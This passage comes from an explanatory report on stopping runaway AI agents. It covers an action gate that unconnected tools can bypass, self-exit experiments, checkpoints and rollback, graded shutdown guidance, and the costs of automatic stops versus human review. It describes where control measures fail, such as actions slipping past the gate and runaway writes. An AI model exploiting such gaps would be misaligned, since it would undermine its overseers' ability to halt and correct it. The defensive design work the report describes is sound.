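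This protection requires every action to go through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass the gate, so Khan recommends having the operating system block the tools' access to every network address except SoundGate's. The protection also depends on how keys are assigned. If Cross's account of the DN42 run is right, one key for the whole deployment would have blocked the repeated templates, but a new key for each retry would have let them all through. SoundGate doesn't reverse actions it has already released.

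### Agents that end their own runs

An agent that decides to stop can do so between tool calls, without interrupting a tool that is still running. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of getting an agent to make that decision, using four models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, all now old. In the first, the agent's instructions told it to exit when the task was complete or further progress was unlikely. In the second, the harness prompted the same model after every step to judge whether the run should end.

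Lu and colleagues measured redundant steps, which are those taken after the agent last reached a new subgoal, and progress degradation, which is the progress lost by exiting, compared with a run that had no option to exit. An agent that exits too early takes few redundant steps but loses progress, while one that exits too late keeps its progress but takes many redundant steps.

With the separate question after every step, the largest model gave these results:

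| Tasks | Success without exit | Success with exit | Average steps without exit | Average steps with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 76.1% | 70.2% | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Grid navigation | 49.1% | 42.0% | 26.4 | 13.3 |
| Science experiments | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.4 | 17.4 |

Average progress fell by less than 4 percentage points and success by 6 to 7. Lu and colleagues describe this loss of performance as minor, but an operator who needs a finished ledger gets little from one that is three-quarters done. On grid navigation, the separate question cut the smallest Llama model's success from 41.1% to 16.1%. The wording of the exit instruction also affected the models differently, so Lu and colleagues chose a stricter or milder version for each one.

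An early exit can leave steps for another model to finish the task. When a Mistral model exited a household task early, a larger Llama model took over for the rest of the 40-step limit, and success improved by more than 10%. The larger model solved 76% of these tasks by itself, so most of the gain probably came from access to a better model. This handoff won't happen if the agent has to start it and doesn't detect that it is in trouble. In run B, each correction looks successful to the agent, so nothing obvious would prompt it to exit.

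### Safe states, checkpoints and rollback

Stopping an agent between calls isn't always a good idea. Suppose the ledger agent has to move 1,000 entries from old account codes to new ones, and a false alarm stops it after 600. A report under either set of codes would now be wrong, so stopping halfway is worse than either not starting or letting the agent finish.

A safe state is one the system can stay in without further harm. For the ledger, that means the accounts are consistent, no change is half made and no job is still running. A developer has to identify safe points in advance, for example after each complete account. The harness can then let a healthy run reach the next safe point before stopping it, but a runaway run will do more harm in the meantime. Smaller batches shorten this wait. The agent could also work on a copy that replaces the real ledger only after a check.

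Rollback means returning to an earlier safe state, which requires checkpoints saved during the run. Each checkpoint must contain copies of both the ledger and the agent's conversation. If the harness restores only the ledger, the conversation will still include corrections that are no longer in the ledger. If it restores only the conversation, the agent may repeat corrections that are already in the ledger. A similar problem occurred in Khan's tests of resuming a run, where LangGraph restarted the interrupted step and repeated an effect that had already happened.

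The checkpoint must also come from before the trouble began. In run B, the control charts raise an alarm after round 8, when the most recent checkpoint might be from the end of round 7. Restoring it would keep 8 runaway writes. The harness needs to return to the end of round 5, so it must keep several checkpoints and choose the right one. Even TrajAD, a checker trained to find the first faulty step, often failed to locate it. If the alarm is false, going back three rounds discards about six correct writes.

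Restoring an old copy of a shared ledger also erases changes that other people made in the meantime. Reversing only the agent's writes with new entries preserves other people's work, but it needs a record of every old value, and it doesn't undo any payment someone has already made to a supplier because of a wrong entry. An email cannot be recalled once someone has read it, so the check on actions like this has to come before the agent takes them.

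After a rollback, the agent may follow the same path again, so the harness should change something, such as the instructions or the model. It should also limit the number of rollbacks, since they could otherwise become a loop themselves.

### Matching the response to the stakes

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) recommends automated monitors that either halt the agent or refer the case to a person. It bases the strength of the controls on three factors:

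- the stakes, which are higher for an agent that handles health or financial data than for one that summarises text
- reversibility, which is low for payments, deletions and messages
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing its own tools

The report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and can overwhelm people with alarms if it is poorly configured. For the ledger agent, this approach would allow mild responses while the agent is only reading, and require a check before it makes a payment.

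In 2026, researchers, AI companies and government bodies from 13 countries agreed in Singapore on guidance for managing agents. It recommends escalating interventions, from slowing and pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. A person should also be able to redirect an agent without ending the whole task. The shutdown mechanism should operate outside the agent's control, and whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should be responsible for reversing its effects. The guidance leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, according to how serious the problem is.

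Graded responses help because an alarm that continues after a mild response is further evidence of a runaway. Suppose an alarm returns in the next round in 90% of runaway runs and 10% of healthy ones. The chance of a runaway then rises from 1.4% after the first alarm to 11% after a second and 54% after a third. The increase would be smaller if the same unusual healthy runs kept setting off the alarm. The drawback of waiting is that the agent can keep acting, as in run B, which makes 10 more writes in round 9 alone.

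### Automatic stops or human review

The choice between a stop and a review depends partly on how often reviewers make mistakes. The volunteers who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger approved 24% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of safe ones. Suppose people reviewing paused runs made mistakes at the same rates, each review cost $5, and the pause held while they decided. With $150 of preventable harm and $20 lost when a healthy run stops, the expected costs would be:

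| Chance of a runaway | Do nothing | Human review | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, after one alarm | $2 | $8 | $20 |
| 11%, after two | $17 | $12 | $18 |
| 54%, after three | $80 | $26 | $9 |

Stopping a run automatically has a lower expected loss than sending it for review when the chance of a runaway exceeds about 23%. That figure depends heavily on the reviewers' error rates, which come from a different task. Reviewers of paused runs might make fewer errors with more time, or more errors if nearly every alarm they saw was false.

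An experiment could replace these assumptions with measurements. Researchers would run agents on copies of real systems and randomly assign each alarm one of three responses: continue, pause for review or stop. They would include a realistic share of healthy runs, so that reviewers faced the usual number of false alarms. For each response, they would record the harm done, the good work lost, the time people spent and any effects that occurred after the command.

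The experiment should also measure the cost of restarting a run after a mistaken stop. If a checkpoint reduced that cost from $20 to $1, an automatic stop would be cheaper than a $5 review at every probability of runaway behaviour, and cheaper than doing nothing even after a single alarm.
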